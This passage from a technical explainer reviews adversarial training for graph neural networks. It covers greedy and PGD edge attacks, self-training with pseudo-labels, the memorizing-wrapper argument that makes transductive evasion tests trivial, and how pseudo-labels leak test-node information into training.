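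Xu and colleagues call the result a universal defense because the trained networks also withstood a greedy attack and a PGD attack with the Carlini–Wagner loss. This is narrow evidence for "universal", since two of the three test attacks use the same algorithm with different losses, and one of those two is the attack used in training.

The two networks being compared also differed in size. The adversarially trained GCN had 32 hidden units and the ordinary one had 16, because Xu and colleagues expected the harder task to need a larger network. They report no results for an ordinary GCN with 32 units, so the effect of the extra units is unknown.

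### A cheaper attack inside the loop

PGD needs a variable for every pair of nodes, repeated projections and a round of sampling. *Towards an Efficient and General Framework of Robust Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) replaced it with a greedy attack that flips whole edges from the start.

The greedy attack computes the gradient of the loss for every node pair and reverses the sign for existing edges, because removing an edge lowers its entry in the adjacency matrix. It then flips the batch of pairs with the highest values and records them so that it cannot flip them back. It repeats these steps until it has used up the budget. With batches of 5% of the budget, it computes the gradient 20 times.

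A second version uses no gradients. It flips a random batch of pairs, keeps the flips if the loss rises, and undoes them otherwise. It needs even less memory because it doesn't store gradients for absent edges.

| Attack on an ordinary GCN | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 28.9% | 16.9% |
| Random trial and error | 24.9% | 33.1% | 18.8% |
| Greedy | 25.8% | 35.2% | 19.3% |
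| PGD, cross-entropy | 28.0% | 36.0% | not feasible |

Both attacks were weaker than PGD but ran faster, and both could handle Pubmed. The 2020 paper probably used the same budget as the 2019 paper, 5% of the edges, because its PGD figures are identical. It gives the budget as 5% of $N$, its symbol for the number of nodes, which would allow 135 flips on Cora instead of about 264.

Training against the weaker greedy attack worked about as well as training against the stronger PGD attack. A GCN trained against the greedy attack misclassified 20.4% of Cora's test papers under that attack and 22.7% under PGD. A GCN trained against PGD misclassified 20.8% under the greedy attack and 22.0% under PGD. Clean error was about 18% for both. The paper gives a standard deviation of 3 points for the 22.7%, so the differences are too small to show which training method is better.

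Xu and colleagues presented the greedy version as a way to make robust training practical on massive graphs. They tested the attacks on Pubmed but the training only on Cora, where PGD was already feasible.

Somewhat surprisingly, the choice of training attack made little difference. According to Gosch and colleagues, both the 2019 and the 2020 paper combined adversarial training with self-training, which is one possible reason.

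### Self-training

Self-training is an older technique for making up for scarce labels. It has three steps:

1. Train a first network $f_{\theta'}$ in the ordinary way on the clean graph, using the $m$ true labels.
2. Record its prediction $\hat y_i=f_{\theta'}(A,X)_i$ for every unlabeled node. These predictions are the pseudo-labels.
3. Start again with random weights and train a second network on all nodes, with true labels where they exist and pseudo-labels elsewhere.

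The second network is the one that the developer keeps. If its training is adversarial, the objective becomes

$$\min_\theta\max_{\tilde A\in\Phi(A)}\left\{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde A,X)_i,y_i\big)+\sum_{i=m+1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde A,X)_i,\hat y_i\big)\right\}.$$

The pseudo-labels stay fixed while the graph changes, so the second sum in effect trains the network to make the same predictions on the attacked graph as the first network made on the clean one.

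This sum dominates the objective. On Cora, it has 2,568 terms, compared with 140 for the true labels. If the first network misclassifies about 18% of the unlabeled papers, about 460 pseudo-labels are wrong, and the second network learns those too.

The pseudo-labels also change the attack inside the training loop. Without them, only the 140 labeled papers count towards the loss, so the attacker has reason to use its whole budget of 264 flips around them. That is almost two flips per labeled paper, and the average paper has about four neighbors. The resulting graphs would look very different from those in the test, where the attacker has to spread the same number of flips over 1,000 papers. With pseudo-labels, every paper in the graph counts towards the loss, so the training attack spreads its changes more widely.

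In a transductive experiment, the unlabeled nodes include the test nodes, so the second network trains on predictions for the same nodes later used to measure its robustness. Gosch and colleagues found that most of the gain reported in 2019 came from training on these predictions.

### Perturbing features, hidden layers or the spectrum

Of the eight earlier works that Gosch and colleagues list, they count only the two led by Kaidi Xu as solving the min-max objective for edges directly. Most other methods perturb something that already consists of continuous numbers, which makes the attack much simpler. For node features, the developer adds a matrix $\delta$ to $X$ and repeats the step

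$$\delta\leftarrow\Pi\big(\delta+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_\delta L)\big),$$

where $\Pi$ returns every entry to a range such as −0.01 to 0.01. There is no need for a relaxation or for rounding. But on Cora, where a feature records whether a paper contains a word, adding 0.01 to an entry does not correspond to any edit of the paper. The perturbation works mainly as a regularizer: the network has to fit a small region around each training example instead of a single point, which can reduce overfitting.

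Several of these methods therefore aim at accuracy on clean graphs. The best known is FLAG (Free Large-scale Adversarial Augmentation on Graphs), which Kong and colleagues introduced in 2020 as a form of data augmentation. "Free" refers to an idea from image classification, where one backward pass can supply the gradients for both the perturbation and the weights, so the attack adds little computation. Deng and colleagues (2019) used virtual adversarial training, which looks for the perturbation that most changes the network's own prediction. Since this requires no true label, it also works on unlabeled nodes. *CAP* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) perturbs the weights and features together, also to improve generalization.

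Others aim at robustness. Feng and colleagues (2019) added a penalty that discourages perturbations of one node's features from spreading to its neighbors. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, trained for certified robustness to changes in node features. They relaxed the network and the set of permitted changes to efficiently find predictions that no permitted change would alter, and they included unlabeled nodes in the training. Ordinary GCNs had few certifiable nodes, and robust training increased robustness by up to a factor of four. Their guarantee does not cover changes to edges.

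Jin and Zhang (2019) wanted to protect against edge changes but perturbed the first hidden layer instead of the edges. Edge changes reach the rest of the network through that layer, so a network that tolerates shifts there should also tolerate some changes to the graph.

Li and colleagues (2022) perturbed the graph's spectrum. A symmetric adjacency matrix can be written as $A=\sum_k\lambda_k v_kv_k^\top$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ and eigenvectors $v_k$. Raising $\lambda_k$ by a small $\delta$ adds $\delta\,v_kv_k^\top$ to $A$, which slightly changes the weights between many pairs of nodes at once. An attacker who flips edges makes large changes to a few pairs, so robustness to spectral perturbations may not carry over to edge flips and must be tested separately.

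### Newer versions

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks*, propose to replace all these variants with perturbations of the hidden layers, a method they call PerturbEmbedding. Their argument starts from a layer without its nonlinear function, $H=AXW$. Changing the edges, the features or the weights gives

$$\begin{aligned}(A+\Delta_A)XW&=H+\Delta_AXW,\\ A(X+\Delta_X)W&=H+A\Delta_XW,\\ AX(W+\Delta_W)&=H+AX\Delta_W.\end{aligned}$$

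In each case the result is $H$ plus some shift $\Delta_H$, so a method that perturbs $H$ directly can imitate all three.

The equations are correct, but they do not show that training on shifts in $H$ protects against edge attacks. PerturbEmbedding limits the size of the shift, while an edge attacker has a limit on the number of flips, and a single flip can cause a large shift at one node. In the earlier example, one false link moved paper $v$'s score by 0.29, and training with shifts of at most 0.1 would never have included that case.

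Most of Yang and colleagues' evidence concerns accuracy on clean graphs. They used a GCN to compare PerturbEmbedding with earlier methods, including the edge-based training of 2019. In three of their datasets, unlike in citation networks, neighbors often belong to different classes. Chameleon and Squirrel consist of linked Wikipedia pages, classified by monthly traffic, and Penn94 is a Facebook network of students, classified by gender. The table shows accuracy in percent.

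| Training | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | Chameleon | Squirrel | Penn94 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.3 | 76.7 | 87.4 | 64.6 | 50.7 | 82.1 |
| Edges (2019 method) | 87.8 | 78.0 | 87.7 | 59.7 | 39.0 | 72.4 |
| Features (FLAG) | 87.5 | 75.5 | 87.9 | 66.5 | 50.1 | out of memory |
| PerturbEmbedding | 88.1 | 78.6 | 88.0 | 68.5 | 56.5 | 83.0 |

On Cora, all the results are within one percentage point of each other, and the standard deviations are about as large. Accuracy is higher than in the 2019 experiments because Yang and colleagues used far more labels. Their text gives the share of labeled papers as 60%, but their dataset table gives it as 48%.

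The differences on the other three graphs are much larger. Edge-based adversarial training lowered the GCN's clean accuracy by almost 12 points on Squirrel and 10 on Penn94. Xu and colleagues' claim, based on two citation networks, that it leaves clean accuracy intact does not hold for these graphs. Added edges may be the cause. Yang and colleagues also tried an adversarial method that only deletes edges, and it raised accuracy on Squirrel to 53.2%. But the two methods differ in other ways too. For example, the edge-deleting method uses a second neural network to choose the edges.

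The bottom row somewhat overstates PerturbEmbedding's performance, because it reports the better of the method's random and adversarial versions for each dataset. Across 21 combinations of network and dataset, the random version was better in 11 and the adversarial version in 10. Random noise therefore seems to work as well as an attack for improving clean accuracy.

Yang and colleagues also measured robustness on graphs with up to 30% random extra edges and under two attacks that changed 5% of the edges, PGD and Metattack, the latter designed for poisoning. They report that PerturbEmbedding did better than the other perturbation methods on the noisy graphs. But they describe no inductive split, and they do not say whether they computed the attacks against the network trained with PerturbEmbedding or against an ordinary GCN, in which case the attacks would not be adaptive.

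Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSynGNN*, return to edges. In their system a second neural network, the generator, looks at the features of two nodes and outputs a probability $P_{ij}$ of flipping the edge between them. The classifier then trains on the matrix

$$\tilde A'_{ij}=A_{ij}(1-P_{ij})+(1-A_{ij})P_{ij},$$

which is the same fractional graph that PGD uses, with $P_{ij}$ in place of $s_i$. The difference is that the generator learns a general rule for choosing flips, whereas PGD optimizes a separate number for each pair. A third network, the discriminator, penalizes graphs that look unrealistic.

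Fu and colleagues tested robustness by randomly deleting 5% of the edges in OGBN-Proteins, a protein network with 132,000 nodes, and adding another 5%. AdvSynGNN's ROC-AUC, a measure of how well a classifier ranks correct labels above incorrect ones, fell by 2.05%, compared with 7.95% for a GCN and 5.12% for SGFormer, the best of the other models. Removing the generator lowered AdvSynGNN's score under this perturbation by about two points, so the adversarial part contributed.

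Random changes are a mild test, though. In the 2019 experiments on Cora, even DICE, which uses class labels to pick edges, did far less damage than PGD. A network can therefore tolerate a lot of random noise and still fail against an attacker who follows its gradients. Fu and colleagues report no gradient-based attack, adaptive or otherwise. Neither they nor Yang and colleagues report testing robustness to edge attacks on nodes absent from training.

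## Why a known test graph makes perfect robustness trivial

A developer who has the clean test graph during training can save a copy and use it at test time in place of the graph that arrives. This does not train the model to handle false edges, but Gosch and colleagues prove that it makes any GNN perfectly robust to evasion attacks in the transductive setting, with no adversarial training and no loss of accuracy.

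### The memorizing wrapper

Let $f_\theta$ be a trained GNN, $G=(A,X)$ the clean graph, and $\Phi(G)$ the set of graphs that the attacker may produce from it. The wrapper is a preprocessing step that discards the incoming graph $\tilde G$ and gives the network the stored one:

$$f^{\text{mem}}_\theta(\tilde G)=f_\theta(G)\qquad\text{for every }\tilde G\in\Phi(G).$$

The wrapper makes the same replacement whether or not anyone has changed the graph, so it does not have to detect an attack. It restores the features along with the edges, so neither changing a paper's words nor adding false citations affects the output. Because the output is always the same, the developer could even delete the network and keep only its predictions, which fit into a kilobyte for Cora's 2,568 unlabeled papers and seven possible topics.

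The propositions compare the number of test nodes that a model $f$ misclassifies on the clean graph with the number it misclassifies after the worst permitted attack:

$$L_{\text{clean}}(f)=\sum_{i=m+1}^{n}\mathbf 1\{f(G)_i\neq y_i\},\qquad L_{\text{adv}}(f)=\max_{\tilde G\in\Phi(G)}\ \sum_{i=m+1}^{n}\mathbf 1\{f(\tilde G)_i\neq y_i\}.$$

Both sums run over the $n-m$ test nodes.

Proposition 1 holds for any GNN, good or bad:

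$$L_{\text{clean}}(f_\theta)=L_{\text{clean}}(f^{\text{mem}}_\theta)=L_{\text{adv}}(f^{\text{mem}}_\theta).$$

Wrapping a network does not change its accuracy on the clean graph, and no attack can lower the wrapped network's accuracy. The first equality holds because the two models make identical predictions on the clean graph. The second holds because the wrapped network makes the same predictions for every graph in $\Phi(G)$, so the attacker is maximizing a constant.

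Proposition 2 concerns the optimum that adversarial training is meant to find. Suppose the weights $\theta^*$ give the fewest errors on the clean graph, and suppose the attacker is free to leave the graph unchanged, so that $G\in\Phi(G)$. Then

$$L_{\text{adv}}(f^{\text{mem}}_{\theta^*})=\min_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(f^{\text{mem}}_\theta)\ \le\ \min_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(f_\theta).$$

In words, if the developer puts the best ordinary network into the wrapper, no other choice of weights does better under attack, with or without a wrapper. The proof is short:

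1. An attacker who may leave the graph alone can always cause at least the clean number of errors, so $L_{\text{clean}}(f_\theta)\le L_{\text{adv}}(f_\theta)$ for every $\theta$. The smallest values obey the same inequality: $\min_\theta L_{\text{clean}}(f_\theta)\le\min_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(f_\theta)$.
2. By Proposition 1, $L_{\text{adv}}(f^{\text{mem}}_{\theta^*})=L_{\text{clean}}(f_{\theta^*})$, which is $\min_\theta L_{\text{clean}}(f_\theta)$ by the choice of $\theta^*$.
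3. Proposition 1 applies to all other weights too, so $\min_\theta L_{\text{clean}}(f_\theta)=\min_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(f^{\text{mem}}_\theta)$. Together with step 2 this gives the equality in the proposition, and step 1 gives the inequality.

### An example with 100 test nodes

Suppose a GNN classifies 80 of 100 test nodes correctly on the clean graph and 50 after an attack. With the wrapper, the same GNN gets 80 right under every attack, including one that rewires the entire graph. Suppose adversarial training produces a second GNN that gets 79 right on the clean graph and 70 after the attack.

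Later, 20 new nodes join, and the attacker tampers with their edges. The wrapper has no stored edges for these nodes. If it passes their edges on unchanged, the new nodes get no more protection than the ordinary GNN offers. If it drops the edges, the network must classify the new nodes from their features alone. The last column of the table assumes that the wrapper passes the edges on and that each network does as well on the new nodes as on the old ones.

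| Invented model | Old nodes correct, clean graph | Old nodes correct, after the attack | New nodes correct, after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GNN | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 10 of 20 |
| Ordinary GNN in the wrapper | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 10 of 20 |
| Adversarially trained GNN | 79 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 14 of 20 |

Of the three, the wrapper would rank first in a transductive test, although only the adversarially trained network has learned to tolerate false edges. Neither proposition extends to the new nodes, because the training graph contains no information about their edges.

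### What the proof assumes

The assumption that the attacker may leave the graph unchanged is mild. Gosch and colleagues point out that $\Phi(G)$ is supposed to contain the graphs close to $G$, and all common definitions include $G$ itself. A budget of at most $\Delta$ flips includes it because zero flips are allowed.

The assumption would fail for an attacker who had to flip exactly ten edges. If every permitted set of ten flips corrected at least one of the GNN's errors, the unwrapped network would get at least 81 nodes right in the worst case, and the wrapper's 80 would no longer be optimal. Proposition 1 would still hold, because the wrapper's output would not change.

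Proposition 2 also idealizes the training. The weights $\theta^*$ minimize errors on the test nodes, whose labels the developer does not have, so real training can only approximate them. This does little damage to the argument. If the trained network makes $\delta$ more errors on the clean graph than the best possible weights would, the same steps give

$$L_{\text{adv}}(f^{\text{mem}}_\theta)\le\min_{\theta'}L_{\text{adv}}(f_{\theta'})+\delta .$$

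In the example, if the best weights would misclassify 17 of the 100 nodes, the wrapper, which misclassifies 20, makes at most three more errors than the most robust GNN of that architecture.

### Memory without a stored graph

It is hard to write a test rule that forbids the wrapper as a cheat. Formally, the wrapper is a preprocessing defense, and researchers accept other defenses of that type, such as deleting edges between dissimilar nodes. A ban on storing the graph would not be enough either, because a model can memorize the test nodes without storing the graph.

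*Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of this. The paper is about certificates against an attacker who controls whole nodes and can rewrite their features to influence the predictions for other nodes. It notes that transductive learning combined with an evasion attack leaves no separate test data. A developer could train a GNN, record its predictions, and then overfit a multilayer perceptron (MLP) to them. The MLP would usually be accurate on the recorded nodes. It is a plain neural network that here reads only a node's own features, so an attacker could not affect its prediction for a node by changing edges or other nodes.

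This MLP contains no copy of the graph, so a ban on stored graphs would not exclude it. Both the MLP and the wrapper are perfectly robust to edge changes, but the MLP is somewhat weaker because an attacker who edits a node's own features may still change the prediction for that node.

Even an adaptive attack would find no harmful edge for either model, because no edge affects the output. A certificate would not reveal the problem either, because the predictions are stable and an exact certificate would confirm every one of them. Certified accuracy, worst-case accuracy and accuracy under attack would all equal the accuracy on the clean graph. Scholten and colleagues therefore ran their main experiments on held-out nodes, though they also report transductive results and used the transductive setting to compare with an older certificate.

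Ordinary transductive accuracy is still meaningful. Getting 80 of 100 papers right on the clean graph is a real result, because the test labels stay hidden and a copy of the graph does not contain a paper's topic. But a defender with that copy can subtract $A$ from $\tilde A$ to find every edge the attacker flipped. Gosch and colleagues observe that transductive evasion is, strictly speaking, a form of inductive learning, since the test graph differs from the training graph, but the attack is the only source of change. The defender can therefore treat every difference as malicious.

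The same weakness appeared in the KDD Cup 2020, a public competition in which some contestants attacked a large academic graph by injecting new nodes and others defended it. Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2021) remark in *Graph Robustness Benchmark* that the test nodes were available during training, so a defender could memorize the benign nodes and recognize the injected ones. The defender could then delete the injected nodes without knowing how the attack worked. Zheng and colleagues called the setting imperfect and hid the test nodes from the defender in their own benchmark.

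### Poisoning

The argument does not apply to poisoning, because the defender has only the altered graph and a wrapper would store the false edges along with the genuine ones. If a GNN trained on that graph classifies 60 of 100 test nodes correctly, the wrapper preserves those 60 predictions but corrects none of the 40 errors.

Zheng and colleagues discuss this case while criticizing the common requirement that a poisoning attack keep the altered graph close enough to the original for the change to go unnoticed. Defenders who have the original graph can train on it. Usually they don't have it, so they can't measure how close the two graphs are. Even if they noticed an odd distribution of neighbor counts, they would have trouble finding the edges responsible.

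Transductive poisoning therefore remains a meaningful test as long as the defender has no clean copy of the graph. Without one, the defender has to tell false edges from genuine ones using other evidence, such as differences between the features of linked nodes.

### When storing the graph is a legitimate defense

For a closed archive, the wrapper is a sensible security measure. The owner can classify every document once, save the results, and never run the network again, so later edge changes don't affect the saved results. Keeping a backup of them also takes far less computation than adversarial training.

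Most deployed systems instead classify new data. Zheng and colleagues describe the typical case as a model that its owner trained on trusted data and now applies to, for example, new users of a service. In intermediate cases, old nodes stay but their edges may change, and the usefulness of a stored copy depends on how often old nodes form genuine new links.

Two papers rarely gain a citation between them years after publication, because their reference lists are fixed. If such an edge appears, the defender has good reason to remove it. But in a social network, two long-standing members can become friends at any time. Suppose that, after training, members form 30 genuine friendships and an attacker adds 10 false ones. The wrapper would delete all 40, and its predictions would stay the same as they were at training.

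A stored copy of the training graph can also help a defender in an inductive test. Akhondzadeh and colleagues point out that a defender can easily reverse changes between two nodes that were both present in training, so their attack concentrates on node pairs that include at least one of the attacked nodes.

### How close published models came

The propositions show that the objective of transductive adversarial training has a worthless optimum, but not that any published model reached it. The 2019 networks of Xu and colleagues clearly did not. On Cora, a 5% attack raised the error of their adversarially trained GCN by about four percentage points, whereas an ordinary GCN in the wrapper would have lost no accuracy under an attack of any size.

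A GCN cannot copy the wrapper exactly, because its fixed averaging uses whatever edges it is given. Its best possible worst-case error may therefore be well above the wrapper's, which is why Proposition 2 has an inequality on the right. How close a trained network can get to the wrapper depends on whether its architecture lets it ignore the edges. In later experiments by Gosch and colleagues, a more flexible network trained on pseudo-labels came very close.

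The flaw is in the test, and adversarial training can still work on nodes the defender has not seen. Zheng and colleagues reported some evidence for this in 2021. They trained RobustGCN, a GCN variant designed to resist attacks, on graphs with adversarially injected nodes, and tested it on held-out nodes from a revised version of Cora. Under SPEIT, the injection attack that won the KDD Cup, accuracy was 85.2% with adversarial training and 79.9% without. The wrapper cannot explain this gain, because the test nodes were absent from training. However, the attacks were not adaptive, because the benchmark computes them on an ordinary GCN and transfers them to the defended model. Injected nodes are also a different threat from flipped edges.

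Later researchers have accepted the criticism but have not always changed their experiments. Akhondzadeh and colleagues cite the memorization argument as their reason for testing inductively. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) also describes the flaw and calls the inductive setup more realistic, but it keeps the transductive setup for its own GNN experiment and leaves the inductive one to future work. Conformal prediction gives each node a set of possible labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, and it uses some labeled nodes to calibrate the size of these sets. Here the defender trains and calibrates on the clean graph before the attacker changes it, so a wrapper that memorizes the clean graph would keep the original guarantee under any attack.

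## How pseudo-labels carry test information into training

A GCN cannot store a copy of the clean graph, but the pseudo-labels used in self-training partly substitute for one. They are a first network's predictions from the clean edges, and in a transductive experiment they include predictions for the test nodes.

### From clean edges to training targets

For a single test paper, the leak takes four steps:

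1. The first network classifies the paper on the clean graph. Its prediction depends on the paper's words and on its genuine citations.
2. The developer adds this prediction to the training targets.
3. The second network trains on attacked graphs. The attack may change the paper's edges in every round, but the target stays the same, so the weight updates push the network towards giving that answer with any set of edges.
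4. After training, the attacker changes the edges of the test graph, and the evaluator checks whether the network still classifies the paper correctly.

In symbols, the information travels along the path

$$A\ \longrightarrow\ \hat y_i=f_{\theta'}(A,X)_i\ \longrightarrow\ \theta\ \longrightarrow\ f_\theta(\tilde A,X)_i .$$

An evasion attacker controls only $\tilde A$ and cannot change the weights $\theta$. By the time of the attack, those weights already contain whatever the clean edges contributed to $\hat y_i$.

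If a second network returned every pseudo-label under every attack, its predictions would match those of the first network inside the memorizing wrapper. Memorizing the pseudo-labels can therefore keep an attack from reducing accuracy, but it cannot raise accuracy above what the first network achieves on the clean graph.

In the earlier one-layer example, paper $v$ scored +0.5 on its own words, its two neighbors canceled each other, and a false link to a paper scoring −1 moved $v$ to topic 2. With self-training, $v$ has the pseudo-label "topic 1" from the clean graph. When the training attack adds the false link, the total becomes negative, so the weight update raises the score of $v$'s own words. If the other scores stay the same, $v$ remains in topic 1 once its own score exceeds +1. With more false links, it would need a higher score. The network can raise the score by giving more weight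 to words that few other papers contain, but this doesn't help it classify a new paper with different words.

The share of pseudo-labels that belong to test nodes depends on the split. In the 2019 experiment on Cora, the 1,000 test papers made up 39% of the 2,568 unlabeled papers. Gosch and colleagues used 20 papers per topic for training, 20 per topic for validation and the rest for testing, so well over 90% of the unlabeled papers were test papers.

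### Which step produced the gain

The 2019 comparison between ordinary and adversarial training changed the attacks during training, the pseudo-labels and the number of hidden units at the same time. Gosch and colleagues separated the effects of the first two by training a GCN on transductive Cora in four ways. The adversarial versions used a PGD attack that could change 10% of the edges.

| | Training on the true labels only | Training on true labels and pseudo-labels |
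|---|---|---|
| **Clean graph during training** | Baseline | Most of the gain in robust accuracy |
| **Attacked graphs during training** | Can be less robust than the baseline | Slightly more robust than pseudo-labels alone |

So most of the improvement came from self-training, which involves no attack. The standard GCN in the experiments had 64 hidden units, so network size does not explain the differences either.

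Gosch and colleagues call it surprising that adversarial training alone can reduce robustness. A likely reason is that, without pseudo-labels, the training attack concentrates on the 140 labeled papers. A budget of 10% of all edges would allow almost four flips per labeled paper, enough to overwhelm its genuine citations. The network then learns the classes from badly corrupted examples.

Gosch and colleagues found the same ranking with other architectures on Cora, with the training budget halved to 5%, and with the 10% experiment repeated on Citeseer. They conclude that the result does not depend on the architecture, the dataset or the strength of the attack. That is a broad conclusion to draw from two small citation networks with 20 labels per class and two budgets. Self-training should matter less where most nodes already have true labels, and it could do harm where the first network's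 pseudo-labels are often wrong.

The four-way comparison suggests that most of the six-point gain Xu and colleagues reported on Cora in 2019 would have appeared without any attack during training. However, the network they trained with a 5% budget had almost no advantage over the ordinary GCN under a 10% attack, which fits this explanation poorly. If pseudo-labels alone provided most of the protection, some of it should have remained at 10%, and the comparison does not explain why so little did.

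### Accuracy that barely responds to the attack

A GCN uses only part of the leaked information. To see how much a model could use, Gosch and colleagues adversarially trained GPRGNN on pseudo-labels. This network classifies each node from its own features, then combines the result with its neighbors' results using learned weights. During training, the attack could change as many edges as the graph contained, a budget of 100%.

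The table shows GPRGNN's test accuracy in percent. FGSM here is a greedy attack that flips one edge at a time. Greedy R-BCD searches random blocks of node pairs, as PR-BCD does.

| Attack | Cora, no attack | Cora, 25% of edges | Cora, 100% of edges | Citeseer, no attack | Citeseer, 25% of edges | Citeseer, 100% of edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 82.0 | 81.8 | 81.7 | 71.8 | 71.7 | 71.8 |
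| PR-BCD | 82.0 | 81.6 | 81.4 | 71.8 | 71.7 | 71.4 |
| Greedy R-BCD | 82.0 | 81.4 | 80.7 | 71.8 | 71.5 | 71.0 |
| FGSM | 82.0 | 81.3 | 80.6 | 71.8 | 71.5 | 71.0 |

The most damaging attack lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points on Cora and 0.8 on Citeseer. The drop on Cora-ML was similar, from 81.8% to 80.9% after FGSM changed 100% of the edges. By comparison, a PGD attack on only 20% of Cora's edges had lowered the accuracy of the ordinary GCN of 2019 by about 22 points.

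A flat curve alone is not suspicious, because a network that ignores the edges has a perfectly flat one. But such a network should also be much less accurate than a GCN. In Li, Han and Wu's comparison, its accuracy was about 56%, against 80% for a GCN. GPRGNN had the flat curve of a network that ignores the edges and the accuracy of a GCN.

To see why this points to memorization, suppose the attacker deletes every edge, which a budget of 100% allows. Each prediction then depends only on the paper's own words, so

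worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy on the graph without edges = accuracy of a classifier that reads only the words.

If such a classifier could classify only about 56% of the test papers correctly, no GNN could have a worst-case accuracy above 56% at this budget. Either all the attacks in the table missed a far more damaging set of changes, or GPRGNN could classify about four fifths of Cora's test papers from their words alone. Gosch and colleagues conclude that it could, because it had memorized the pairs of features and pseudo-labels. The pseudo-labels contain what the first network inferred from the clean edges, so GPRGNN no longer needed the edges to make the same predictions. Deleting all the edges and measuring accuracy again would test this directly.

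The network is large enough to store this many pairs. Its first layer alone has about 92,000 weights, one for each combination of Cora's 1,433 words and 64 hidden units, for fewer than 3,000 papers. Most papers also contain a nearly unique combination of those words.

The GCN that Gosch and colleagues trained with the same budget and pseudo-labels lost accuracy rapidly as the attack grew. Its targets contained the same leaked information, but its architecture made it hard to use. In a GCN layer, the words of a paper with four neighbors have a weight of 1/5. Four false links reduce that weight to 1/9, and training cannot prevent this. Raising the paper's own score to compensate also changes the sums of all the papers linked to it. GPRGNN can instead reduce the weight of the neighbors. In the example of paper $v$, if the neighbors have zero weight, the original score of +0.5 keeps $v$ in topic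 1 no matter how many false links the attacker adds. Memorizing the pseudo-label helps when a paper's own words point to the wrong topic, because its score still has to change.

A GCN with a steep curve may therefore still have been trained with the leak. Pseudo-labels for the test nodes could have added several points to its accuracy without preventing it from failing under a large attack.

### Leaked predictions or simply more targets?

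Gosch and colleagues attribute the gain from self-training to the leak. The four-way comparison establishes something narrower, which is that pseudo-labels did more for robustness than attacks during training. Pseudo-labels could help in two ways:

- **Leaked predictions.** The network learns the answers for particular test papers. The benefit is limited to those papers and disappears for new ones.
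- **More targets.** The network trains on 2,708 examples instead of 140, so it gets a better estimate of which words and citation patterns go with which topic. The benefit extends to papers it has never encountered.

The second effect is the original purpose of self-training, and it could plausibly improve robustness too. A network trained on more examples may classify papers with larger margins, so an attacker would need more flips per paper.

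In a transductive experiment with pseudo-labels for every unlabeled node, the general benefit of pseudo-labels and the leak of test information both raise the same test score. Every test node has a pseudo-label, so no group of test nodes gets the general benefit without the leak. GPRGNN's flat curve shows that memorization can account for nearly all of the robustness in an extreme case, but it doesn't show how much memorization contributed in an ordinary GCN at a budget of 5% or 10%.

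To create a comparison group, the developer could use pseudo-labels for a random half of the test papers and leave the other half out of the training loss. Suppose accuracy under attack is 62% with true labels only, 70% for the papers left out and 75% for the papers with pseudo-labels. More targets would then explain eight points of the 13-point gain, and the leak the other five. This estimate would be imperfect because the papers left out remain in the graph, and their clean edges influence their neighbors' pseudo-labels. Removing the test nodes from training altogether is cleaner. When Gosch and colleagues did so, self-training still made a GCN more robust, so the leak is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

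Unlabeled nodes can also be used in robust training without fixed pseudo-labels. In *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, Zügner and Günnemann required every node, labeled or not, to keep a minimum distance from the decision boundary under the worst permitted change to the features. For an unlabeled node, they measured this distance relative to the class the network currently predicts, which can change during training. They stress that this differs from self-training because the unlabeled nodes are used only to make predictions stable.

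The distinction matters less for the leak, because a training procedure can leak test information without storing pseudo-labels. If a developer used the same method against edge attacks in a transductive experiment, the network would base its current prediction for a test node on that node's clean edges, and training would still push it to repeat that prediction on altered graphs.

### How to spot the leak in a method section

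Five questions usually settle the matter:

1. **Are the test nodes and their edges in the training graph?** If they are, the setting is transductive, whatever words the authors use. Xu and colleagues described the test nodes in their 2020 paper as "unseen", although their experiments were transductive.
2. **Does the attack come after training?** If so, the defender had the test nodes' clean edges. In a poisoning experiment, the first network would have to predict from the altered graph, and its pseudo-labels would inherit the damage.
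3. **Which nodes does the training loss cover?** A sum over all nodes, in a dataset with 140 labels, means that the other targets must come from somewhere.
4. **Do predictions on the clean graph serve as targets for test nodes?** Typical signs are the terms "pseudo-labels", "predicted labels", "soft labels", "pre-trained model" and "consistency".
5. **Did the undefended network get the same targets?** If it trained only on true labels, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the attacks from that of the extra targets.

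The two papers by Xu and colleagues show why questions 3 and 4 belong together. The 2019 paper never uses the term self-training. Its attack loss sums over every node in the graph, and its robust training reuses that loss. Xu and colleagues mention in their description of the attack experiments that an independent pre-trained model supplies predicted labels for the test nodes. A reader has to combine these passages to work out where the targets for the unlabeled nodes came from. The 2020 paper's pseudocode passes a single set of labels to both the attack and the weight update, and predicted test labels again appear only in the experimental setup.

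Training two networks in sequence does not necessarily leak test information, though. *Can Adversarial Network Attack be Defended?* (2019) describes smoothing distillation, in which one GCN produces soft labels (a probability for each class) and a second GCN trains on them. The soft labels replace the hard labels of the training nodes, so this step creates no targets for the test nodes. Chen and colleagues proposed a similar defense in *Smoothing Adversarial Training for GNN* (2021).

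That paper is one of the eight earlier works that Gosch and colleagues classify as transductive. The others are the two by Xu and colleagues, the latent-layer method of Jin and Zhang, and four more:

- Deng and colleagues' *Batch Virtual Adversarial Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019)
- Feng and colleagues' *Graph Adversarial Training* (2019)
- Li and colleagues' *Spectral Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Network* (2022)
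- Guo and colleagues' *Learning Robust Representation through Graph Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (2022)

The answer to questions 1 and 2 is yes for all eight, although Guo and colleagues also studied poisoning. The table also lists what the attacker changes, according to Gosch and colleagues, and what is known about the targets.

| Work | Attacker changes | Training signal at the test nodes |
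|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues, 2019 | Features | The network's own predictions before the perturbation |
| Feng and colleagues, 2019 | Features | Agreement with the predictions for linked nodes |
| Jin and Zhang, 2019 | Edges and features | Not covered by the classification |
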